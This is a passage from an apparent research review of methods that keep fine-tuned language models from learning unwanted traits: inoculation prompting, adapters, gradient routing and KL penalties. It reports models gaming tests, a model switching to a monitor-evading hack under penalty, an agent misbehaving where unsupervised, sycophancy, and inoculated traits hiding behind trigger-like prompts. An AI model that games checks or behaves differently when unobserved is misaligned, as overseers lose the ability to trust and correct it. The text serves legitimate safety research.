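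*Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied training data that led models to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. Inoculated models never identified as Hitler without the prompt, but did so 90 per cent of the time with it. Slight paraphrases of the prompt also brought the behaviour back, but removing only "well-known" or "20th-century" did not. In a related test with a different prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent without inoculation. An apparently harmless instruction to adopt the character of a helpful, honest assistant raised the rate significantly.

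The wording of a prompt therefore does not reliably predict what it will trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the activations they produce in the fine-tuned model just before it answers. The behaviour returned more strongly when these activations were closer to those under the training instruction, and this closeness predicted its return better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is only correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5, but developers could use the comparison to look for risky prompts before users find them.

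Another criticism is that any fixed prompt can produce part of the effect. *Inoculation Adapters* recounts a 2026 argument by Riché and Warncke that a model can learn to show all its new traits, wanted or not, only when features of the training prompt are present. All the traits then appear less in tests without that prompt, and a developer might mistake this weaker generalisation for selective removal. The placebo results limit how much this can explain. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which is hard to explain if the prompt merely switches the trait on and off. But the fixed prompt's share of the effect probably varies by task, and a study can't isolate it without an irrelevant prompt for comparison.

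### Clean examples, adapters and new words

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address both criticisms with stratified inoculation prompting. If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model is never trained on the desired behaviour without it. They therefore pair a small set of examples known to be clean with many different prompts that don't instruct the model to show the unwanted trait, including negations of the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the standard version, the clean examples are 5 per cent of the dataset, repeated often enough to make up 25 per cent of training.

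In six setups with one wanted and one unwanted trait, models trained with the variant showed less of the unwanted trait than those trained with plain inoculation and kept more of the wanted one on average. The variant also lowered emergent misalignment in all three setups that used harmful advice. Part of the improvement came from repeating the clean examples, but the variant still did better than plain inoculation with the same repetitions. Mistaking a bad example for a clean one substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while giving the inoculation prompt to a clean example did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

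The trait still returns when someone asks for it directly. Replacing half of the bad answers that follow the instruction in the training data with clean ones roughly halves this effect. A stronger restriction is to make the trait also depend on a password, which the developer can strip from users' messages.

*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights. The researchers first train an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real task. Because the first adapter already produces the trait, training puts little pressure on the second to learn it. Before the model is used, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. Training never pairs the trait with a prompt, so there is no phrase a user could type by accident to trigger it.

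In three setups where plain inoculation created unexpected triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of this method. An automated tool also searched for harmful responses in 20 conversations per model and found no trigger that the original model didn't already have. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no protection, so the effect depends on what the adapter has learned.

Adapters can also suppress traits that no instruction elicits. In one test, the training answers were in French but encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't perform on request. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Plain inoculation failed, because asking the model for a cipher it doesn't know makes it no more likely to produce the encoded text. The models trained with adapters learned to speak French but did not reliably acquire the cipher. However,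 the basic adapter version retains less of the wanted traits on average than plain inoculation. Versions that retain more bring back some of the triggers, and over all nine setups the differences between methods are uncertain.

Africa and Holmes keep the inoculation prompt but make it impossible to type. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's numerical representation, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then use the word as the whole inoculation prompt and include clean examples, as in the stratified method. They delete the word before release.

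In the tasks where the comparison was informative, the ordinary English instruction made 12 to 32 per cent of answers misaligned after stratified inoculation, but at most 8 per cent after training with a new word. In one case the rate fell from 32 to 0.1 per cent. The new word must first acquire its own meaning. When the researchers skipped that step and used a copy of the word "thing" under a new name, typing "thing" brought the trait back almost fully in two models.

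Such words can sometimes be found. When Africa and Holmes used the models' weights to search for effective prompts, they recovered nearly as much of the trait in Gemma as after stratified inoculation with an English label, about half as much in OLMo, and none in Qwen. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an earlier, less successful attempt, which taught a model a special quarantine token in a separate training stage before fine-tuning. Ordinary words still triggered the behaviour. The misalignment score was 0.21 under the default prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine.

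### Sycophancy

A model can stop agreeing with a wrong answer without correcting it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, presented at ICML in 2026, rebuilt the maths task so that models couldn't succeed through shortcuts. It tested 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, each with four random seeds. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement with false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 55.3 points. But the models corrected the user in less than 0.6 per cent of responses in every condition. Otherwise, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false result.

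This is a form of displacement, but it also follows from the method, because inoculation reduces what the model learns from the data without adding examples of the right response. If the training conversations never include a correction, the model has to get the ability to make corrections from elsewhere. This matters less for hard-coded solutions, since a capable model can already write a general program.

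The paper recommends treating the parts of sycophancy as separate targets. Wichers and colleagues had seen a sign of this when prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise but not the agreement. Stratified training could target the agreement more directly, with clean examples in which the model corrects a user. But Africa and Holmes got modest results on sycophancy, which suggests that clean examples alone aren't always enough. Their new word did even worse, with the Qwen model agreeing with 27.4 per cent of wrong answers, close to the 29.8 per cent without inoculation.

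### Does inoculation avoid bypass?

It can, when the model could already show the trait on request and the instruction elicits nearly all of it. In the Spanish example, GPT-4.1 could speak Spanish before the experiment and still can. Inoculation kept fine-tuning from making Spanish the default, so there is no new mechanism to hide. The values of k close to 1 also support this, since a trait hidden behind the instruction would have changed much more with the instruction than without it.

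Emergent misalignment looks different. The cybersecurity prompt triggered answers that the original model never gave, so training had stored something harmful that ordinary prompts didn't reach. Africa and Holmes demonstrate this directly by putting the deleted word back into a finished model. When they did, the trait returned, and the model strongly preferred reckless answers to safe ones. They conclude that their method hides the trait rather than deleting it.

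In such cases inoculation is a form of bypass, because the model keeps the unwanted behaviour and shows it only on some inputs. A penalty suppresses the behaviour on the training inputs but may leave it intact on others. Inoculation instead allows it on the training inputs and relies on users not providing anything similar. The result resembles an implanted trigger, although here the developer knows roughly what the trigger is. Africa and Holmes see an advantage in this for skills such as finding security flaws, which a developer may want to withhold from the public but keep for trusted users.

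Inoculation adapters may come closer to real avoidance, because the trait depends on weights that the developer removes and because the models didn't reliably acquire the cipher. But the searches for triggers used prompts, which can miss what retraining would reveal. A more direct check would be to retrain an inoculated model and the original model on the same few bad examples, without the instruction, and compare the results.

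## Choosing which parts of the network learn from which data

Inoculation adapters keep an unwanted trait in extra weights that the developer later discards, but those weights must first learn the trait in a separate stage. Gradient routing trains the network on wanted and unwanted material together in a single stage. Masks on the gradient confine what the network learns from the unwanted material to a chosen region, which the developer deletes after training. The loss does not penalise the unwanted behaviour, so gradient descent cannot reduce the loss by evading a penalty.

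### Masking the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method as a small change to backpropagation. Each number v that the network computes receives its gradient from the later numbers u that depend directly on it. Gradient routing multiplies each of these contributions by a weight α, which the developer chooses for each training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

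If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient and a negative weight reverses it. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, masking a layer takes two lines:

```
h = layer(x)
x = m * h + (1 - m) * h.detach()
```

Here m is the mask, and `detach()` keeps the value of h but stops gradients from passing through it. The two terms always add up to h, so the layer's output doesn't change. Gradients pass only through the first term, which multiplies them by m. For a text about forests, a developer might set m to 1 for a few neurons and to 0 for the rest of the layer, so that mainly those few learn from it.

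### Removing forests from children's stories

Cloud and colleagues call their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. Their main test used 400,000 simple children's stories and a language model with 28 million parameters. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total.

They added 64 neurons to each of the model's first five layers, then trained it from scratch on all the stories, routing individual words in the forest stories. "Tree" occurred only in those stories, so they routed it fully to the new neurons. "Bird" was about four times as common there as elsewhere, so they routed it partly, while words such as "the" trained the whole network as usual. They then deleted the new neurons and repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 64 stories without forests, usually for two steps or fewer.

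The original neurons had a mask weight of −0.75 for fully routed words, not 0. Training therefore also pushed these neurons away from predicting "tree", a mild form of gradient ascent, so the experiment combines routing with some direct suppression. Deleting the extra neurons from a control model trained without routing made almost no difference.

Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with RMU and with data filtering, which trains a new model without the forest stories. With complete labels, RMU raised the loss on forest stories the most, but retraining on 64 of those stories undid most of the increase. The filtered model resisted retraining best. When they corrected for general damage to the model, gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU, although the two together were more robust than either alone.

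The ranking changed when some forest stories were unlabelled and every method treated them as ordinary stories. Gradient routing then raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. But it also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed.

Sample texts from similar models show that deleting a region has a different effect from never having learned its content. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a filtered model wrote fluently about a shiny character called Bob who goes shopping for thread. The routed model wrote sentences with words missing, such as "The down the an ice cream truck and snow started to fall." Broken language therefore accounts for some of its higher loss, alongside missing knowledge.

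### A gridworld with few labels

Gradient routing can also separate behaviours in reinforcement learning. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but the training signal distinguished the diamond from the ghost only if the square the agent reached was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight.

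An ordinary reward penalised reaching a ghost under oversight and rewarded every other arrival. The agent learned to avoid supervised ghosts and to visit unsupervised ones when they were closer than the diamond, so the penalty displaced the unwanted behaviour to cases without oversight. Training only on episodes with a known outcome also failed when labels were scarce.

For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two subnetworks and rewarded it equally for reaching the diamond or the ghost. Episodes known to reach the diamond updated only one subnetwork, those known to reach the ghost updated only the other, and unlabelled episodes updated both. After training, they switched off the ghost subnetwork. With oversight of 5 per cent of squares, the remaining agent did about as well as the alternatives did with 30 per cent. At 1 per cent, it still beat them. The method relies on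 the agent still acting sensibly with half of its network switched off, and they warn that this is not true in general.

### Absorption

Routing works with incomplete labels because unlabelled examples of the same kind also tend to train the routed region, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples first build useful features in the region. These features also activate on similar unlabelled examples and predict much of their content, which leaves little error for the rest of the network to learn from.

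A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Let f be the part of a behaviour that the routed region produces and r the part that the rest of the network produces, with a target of f + r = 1. Each is the product of two equal weights, like the balanced pair in the gate example, and each starts at 0.001. A share p of the examples has labels and trains only f, while the others train both. With e = 1 − f − r for the remaining error,

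$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2ef, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e\,r$$

which gives

$$r = 0.001\left(\frac{f}{0.001}\right)^{1-p}$$

If half the examples have labels, training ends with f at about 0.97 and r at 0.03. Each part grows in proportion to its own size, so a part with a modest head start ends up with nearly all the behaviour. If a filter removes the labelled half instead, the network still trains on the other half, and r eventually reaches 1.

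The small remainder makes retraining faster. After the region is removed, r takes 2.8 time units to grow from 0.03 to 0.9, compared with 4.6 for a fresh network that starts at 0.001. Absorption is weaker when labels are rare. When a tenth of the examples are labelled, r ends at about 0.34.

The calculation requires the routed region to be active on unlabelled examples. DEMix, an older method that Cloud and colleagues included in their comparison, sends labelled forest stories through one subnetwork and everything else through another. The second subnetwork therefore learns about forests from the unlabelled stories by itself, and deleting the first removed none of the model's knowledge of forests unless every forest story was labelled.

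Absorption can extend to related concepts. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension then also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed 20 words related to virology to a region of the network. Deleting that region at first harmed performance on ordinary text even more than on virology text. After a short repair and retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The virology increase was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed words from the measurement, so the effect extended beyond those words.

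This breadth is useful if the developer can label only part of a subject they want to remove entirely, but it is a drawback if the neighbouring knowledge is worth keeping.

### Selective gradient masking

The original mask stops the gradient at a layer's output, which also changes the gradients that earlier layers receive. It still lets unwanted data update some of the weights that carry signals out of the masked neurons. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems with selective gradient masking, which computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero.

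On examples labelled as unwanted, the whole network makes the prediction, but training updates only the dedicated weights. On some of the examples known to be safe, the dedicated weights are switched off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on all other examples updates all the weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much models learn from unlabelled material outside the dedicated weights. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, then deleted the weights dedicated to Spanish. In one run, a 64-million-parameter model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are very small.

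They also tested the explanation directly by measuring which weights received the larger updates when they applied no mask. Spanish text mainly updated the dedicated weights, as absorption predicts. But the rest of the network received updates of broadly similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into it.

A more realistic experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then retrained each model until it matched an unfiltered model's loss on biology:

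| Method | Retraining steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Masking reduced the model's general knowledge by as much as a 5 or 6 per cent cut in training compute would have. For the neighbouring sciences, the equivalent cut was 38 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the weak filter and 67 per cent for the strict one. Some of the biology knowledge may also have been suppressed rather than removed. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that had been trained less, so that all were equally good at general knowledge. The masked model's loss on biology at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two losses converged.

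In principle, a single training run yields one model with biology knowledge for trusted users and another without it for everyone else. But with the default settings, even before this knowledge was deleted, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary one trained with 85 per cent less compute. Looser masking reduced this compute gap to 30 per cent but made the later removal somewhat less complete.

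### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

In GRAM's main experiment, with an 800-million-parameter model, each batch of specialist data always trained its own module and had a 50% chance of also training the shared weights. Training the shared weights on this data makes the model better at the specialist subjects, but more of that knowledge remains after a module is deleted.

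With complete labels, GRAM came close to the results of separately filtered models using a fifth of their total training compute. So did a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds one LoRA adapter per subject. GRAM was clearly better at removal only when half the training data lacked labels. In that case, after deletion, the GRAM model predicted the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering and for the adapters.

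Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that both GRAM and filtering removed knowledge more completely in larger models. They ran the two largest sizes only once each. The retraining test used about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect more data to bring some knowledge back even in filtered models. It is unknown how later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would affect the separation.

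### Routing reward hacks

The closest test of this approach against penalties is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026). They add two adapters to a frozen language model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an answer as a hack, only the adapter to be deleted learns from it, at double strength. All other answers train both adapters. The monitor never changes the reward, so answers that evade it earn no extra reward.

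Adam's rescaling would have cancelled much of the difference in strength, so Ward and colleagues base the rescaling on the gradient before masking. They also train the model on separate programming problems with only the retained adapter active, so that the model works properly after the deletion.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. The monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the test of its answer with a trivial one, but no other hack. When training penalised each flagged answer, the model stopped replacing the test. Instead, in about 26 per cent of its answers, it removed the check on which numbers it could use. The monitor missed this hack, so a developer relying on it would have seen no hacking.

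During training with gradient routing, up to 38 per cent of answers contained the detectable hack. After deletion, hacks of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the share of clean puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. With the same adapters but no routing, the hack rate was about 22 per cent. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering, which adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the activations during training, reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did as well as routing.

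Absorption probably had little to do with the main result. The model settled on the detectable hack and had little incentive to explore others, so there were hardly any undetected hacks to absorb. Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six small environments, and in some of these it produced undetected hacks throughout. Deletion greatly reduced those too, but either absorption or inoculation by the adapter meant for deletion could explain this. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they didn't find strong separation of the updates between the two sets of weights, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

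They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming sessions. Half the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the routed model produced none on 99 test tasks, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked about 30 per cent of the time. Without that prompt, most methods hacked less than about 5 per cent of the time. These included gradient ascent on the labelled hacks, so direct suppression did well here too. Each method was trained only once.

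The comparison favours routing by design, because Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties lead to undetected hacks. They don't estimate how often this happens in practice, and their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules, not language models. Models trained with routing also often learned the real task less well than models trained with a penalty. A model that hacks in every answer never produces an honest one to learn from, and some useful skills end up in the adapter that gets deleted. Without separate training of the remaining adapter, performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six small environments.

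### Splitting an update into concepts

Gradient routing sorts whole examples or single words. Goodfire wants to go further and choose among the different things that one example teaches. The central figure in Goodfire's essay breaks down the gradient from a maths solution in pirate speech into features found by a sparse autoencoder. According to a footnote, the score of feature i is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(f_i \cdot g_t)$$

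where T is the number of tokens, $a_{i,t}$ is how active the feature is at token t, $f_i$ is its direction in the activations and $g_t$ is the gradient there. A large score, positive or negative, means that making the feature slightly stronger or weaker would noticeably change the loss on this text.

The figure lists features for maths and pirate speech, as well as for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". Each feature has an automatically generated description, so a developer who wants less pirate talk could find the matching features and leave them out of the update, or reverse them so that the pirate text teaches the model not to talk that way.

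The figure shows only which features the loss on one text depends on, not what the weights would learn from thousands of such texts. Goodfire itself calls the technique somewhat hacky and says that interpreting gradients needs much better methods.

The essay does not disclose how to select among the features, saying only that "there are algorithms that allow this". It lists gradient routing, preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning as inspirations. The company says its techniques can already make a model selectively learn and unlearn fairly simple behaviours, but it gives no measurements. It is still only planning a system in which a language model, given a written set of principles, reviews every training example and decides what the trained model should learn from it.

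If the selection works, it could separate lessons that gradient routing can't. A developer can route the word "Arr", but a sentence that explains a sum in pirate grammar teaches both arithmetic and pirate speech with the same words. However, the routing experiments have shown what happens when labels are missing, and the essay includes no such test of its own method.

### Holding good behaviour in place

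Some of the simplest remedies give the model examples of good behaviour and keep it from drifting away from that behaviour, without changing the gradient's path or the prompt. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of this general kind, each with access to a small set of alignment data, meaning examples of how the model should behave.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the misalignment from spreading to other subjects, using about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data made general alignment slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the alignment data and from DPO with aligned and misaligned answers. More elaborate methods, such as restricting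 the weight updates to a supposedly safe subspace, did worse. Soligo and colleagues had independently found the same advantage of a KL penalty over mixed data.

In a second test, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to confirm wrong answers. As alignment data, they used conversations in which the assistant corrects a user about capital cities. A different method worked best this time. Before each update, it removed the part of the task gradient that lay along the gradient of the alignment data. This projection protects good behaviour instead of blocking a fixed concept, so McGrath's objection to projection doesn't directly apply. However, the results varied widely over six training runs, and the KL penalty also did well.

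Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security. A good defence should prevent general misalignment without stopping the model from learning what the customer's data teach, which here means the bad answers themselves. Averaged over the four sets, the results were:

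| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the task data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random good examples added | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
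| Selected good examples added | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The last method performed best overall. It picks ordinary questions and answers that deliberately misaligned models predict much less well than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals. The added examples made up only 5 per cent of the data. Each result comes from a single run.

Adding good examples worked much better here than it did for Azarbal and colleagues, probably partly because of the choice of examples. In a toy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colours to points depending on a trigger word, and then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions. The model forgot the original rule for all other words. Adding examples with one other word usually restored the rule for that word alone, and words about negative emotions were the hardest to protect. A small set of good examples may therefore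 protect only some of the behaviours that training would otherwise change.

### Why holding can work better than pushing

For a single yes-or-no behaviour, the two approaches are almost the same. Suppose the original model misbehaves with probability 0.001 and fine-tuning has raised this to 0.05. The penalty −log(1 − p), where p is the current probability, pushes the behaviour's score down with strength p = 0.05. A KL penalty that averages over the original model's answers pushes it down with strength p − p₀ = 0.049, where p₀ is the original probability.

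A penalty on bad behaviour affects only what the detector flags and doesn't specify a replacement, which is how the models trained against probes could end up writing broken text. The KL penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so on the inputs it covers, it also discourages misbehaviour that nobody has listed. It also specifies the replacement and needs no detector that the model could learn to evade during training.

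A reader of the 2025 comparison objected that a KL penalty should have much the same effect as adding more good examples written by the original model. The two methods may have given different results because answers from another source pull the model towards a new style even where it already behaves well. Kaczér and colleagues found some support for this. When the original model wrote the added answers, 14.5 per cent of the trained model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 18.5 per cent when the added answers were chosen at random from another source. The rate of misalignment was about the same in both cases.

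### The cost to the task

How much a KL penalty interferes with the task depends largely on the data it covers. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate alignment data, where it conflicts with the task only if what the model learns from the task carries over to that data. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the task data themselves, so every new answer the model had to learn also raised the penalty. This is the contested case again, and it explains why their KL penalty nearly halved the rate of bad answers in the subject the model was trained on.

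The conflict was sharpest in an algebra task that redefined symbols such as plus and minus. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the redefined problems, while the KL penalty kept accuracy at 1 per cent or less. The penalty did no harm when the symbols had their usual meanings, or on questions in Faroese, where accuracy rose from zero to 45 per cent, slightly more than without the penalty. This may be because the Faroese answers were in the text provided, while the redefined algebra contradicted what the model had already learned.

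Other defences can fail differently, by limiting how well the model learns the intended task. In reinforcement learning on school maths, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent, but preventative steering left it at 66 per cent or lowered it to 38, depending on the steering strength. The KL penalty reduced final accuracy by only 3 points, and adding batches of good examples did not reduce it. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, too, better-aligned models generally learned less of the task, though longer training with the KL penalty reduced this trade-off.

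Neither comparison included gradient routing, and Ward and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty on separate alignment data, so it is unknown which of the two methods would do better on the same task.

A KL penalty towards the original model also preserves that model's faults. It can stop fine-tuning from making a model flatter its users, but can't remove flattery that was already there. Routing into new adapters has the same limit, because deleting an adapter leaves the frozen model underneath unchanged. These remedies have to be in place before the model learns the behaviour, except for Redirection for Erasing Memory, a method Shilov and colleagues mention that moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training.
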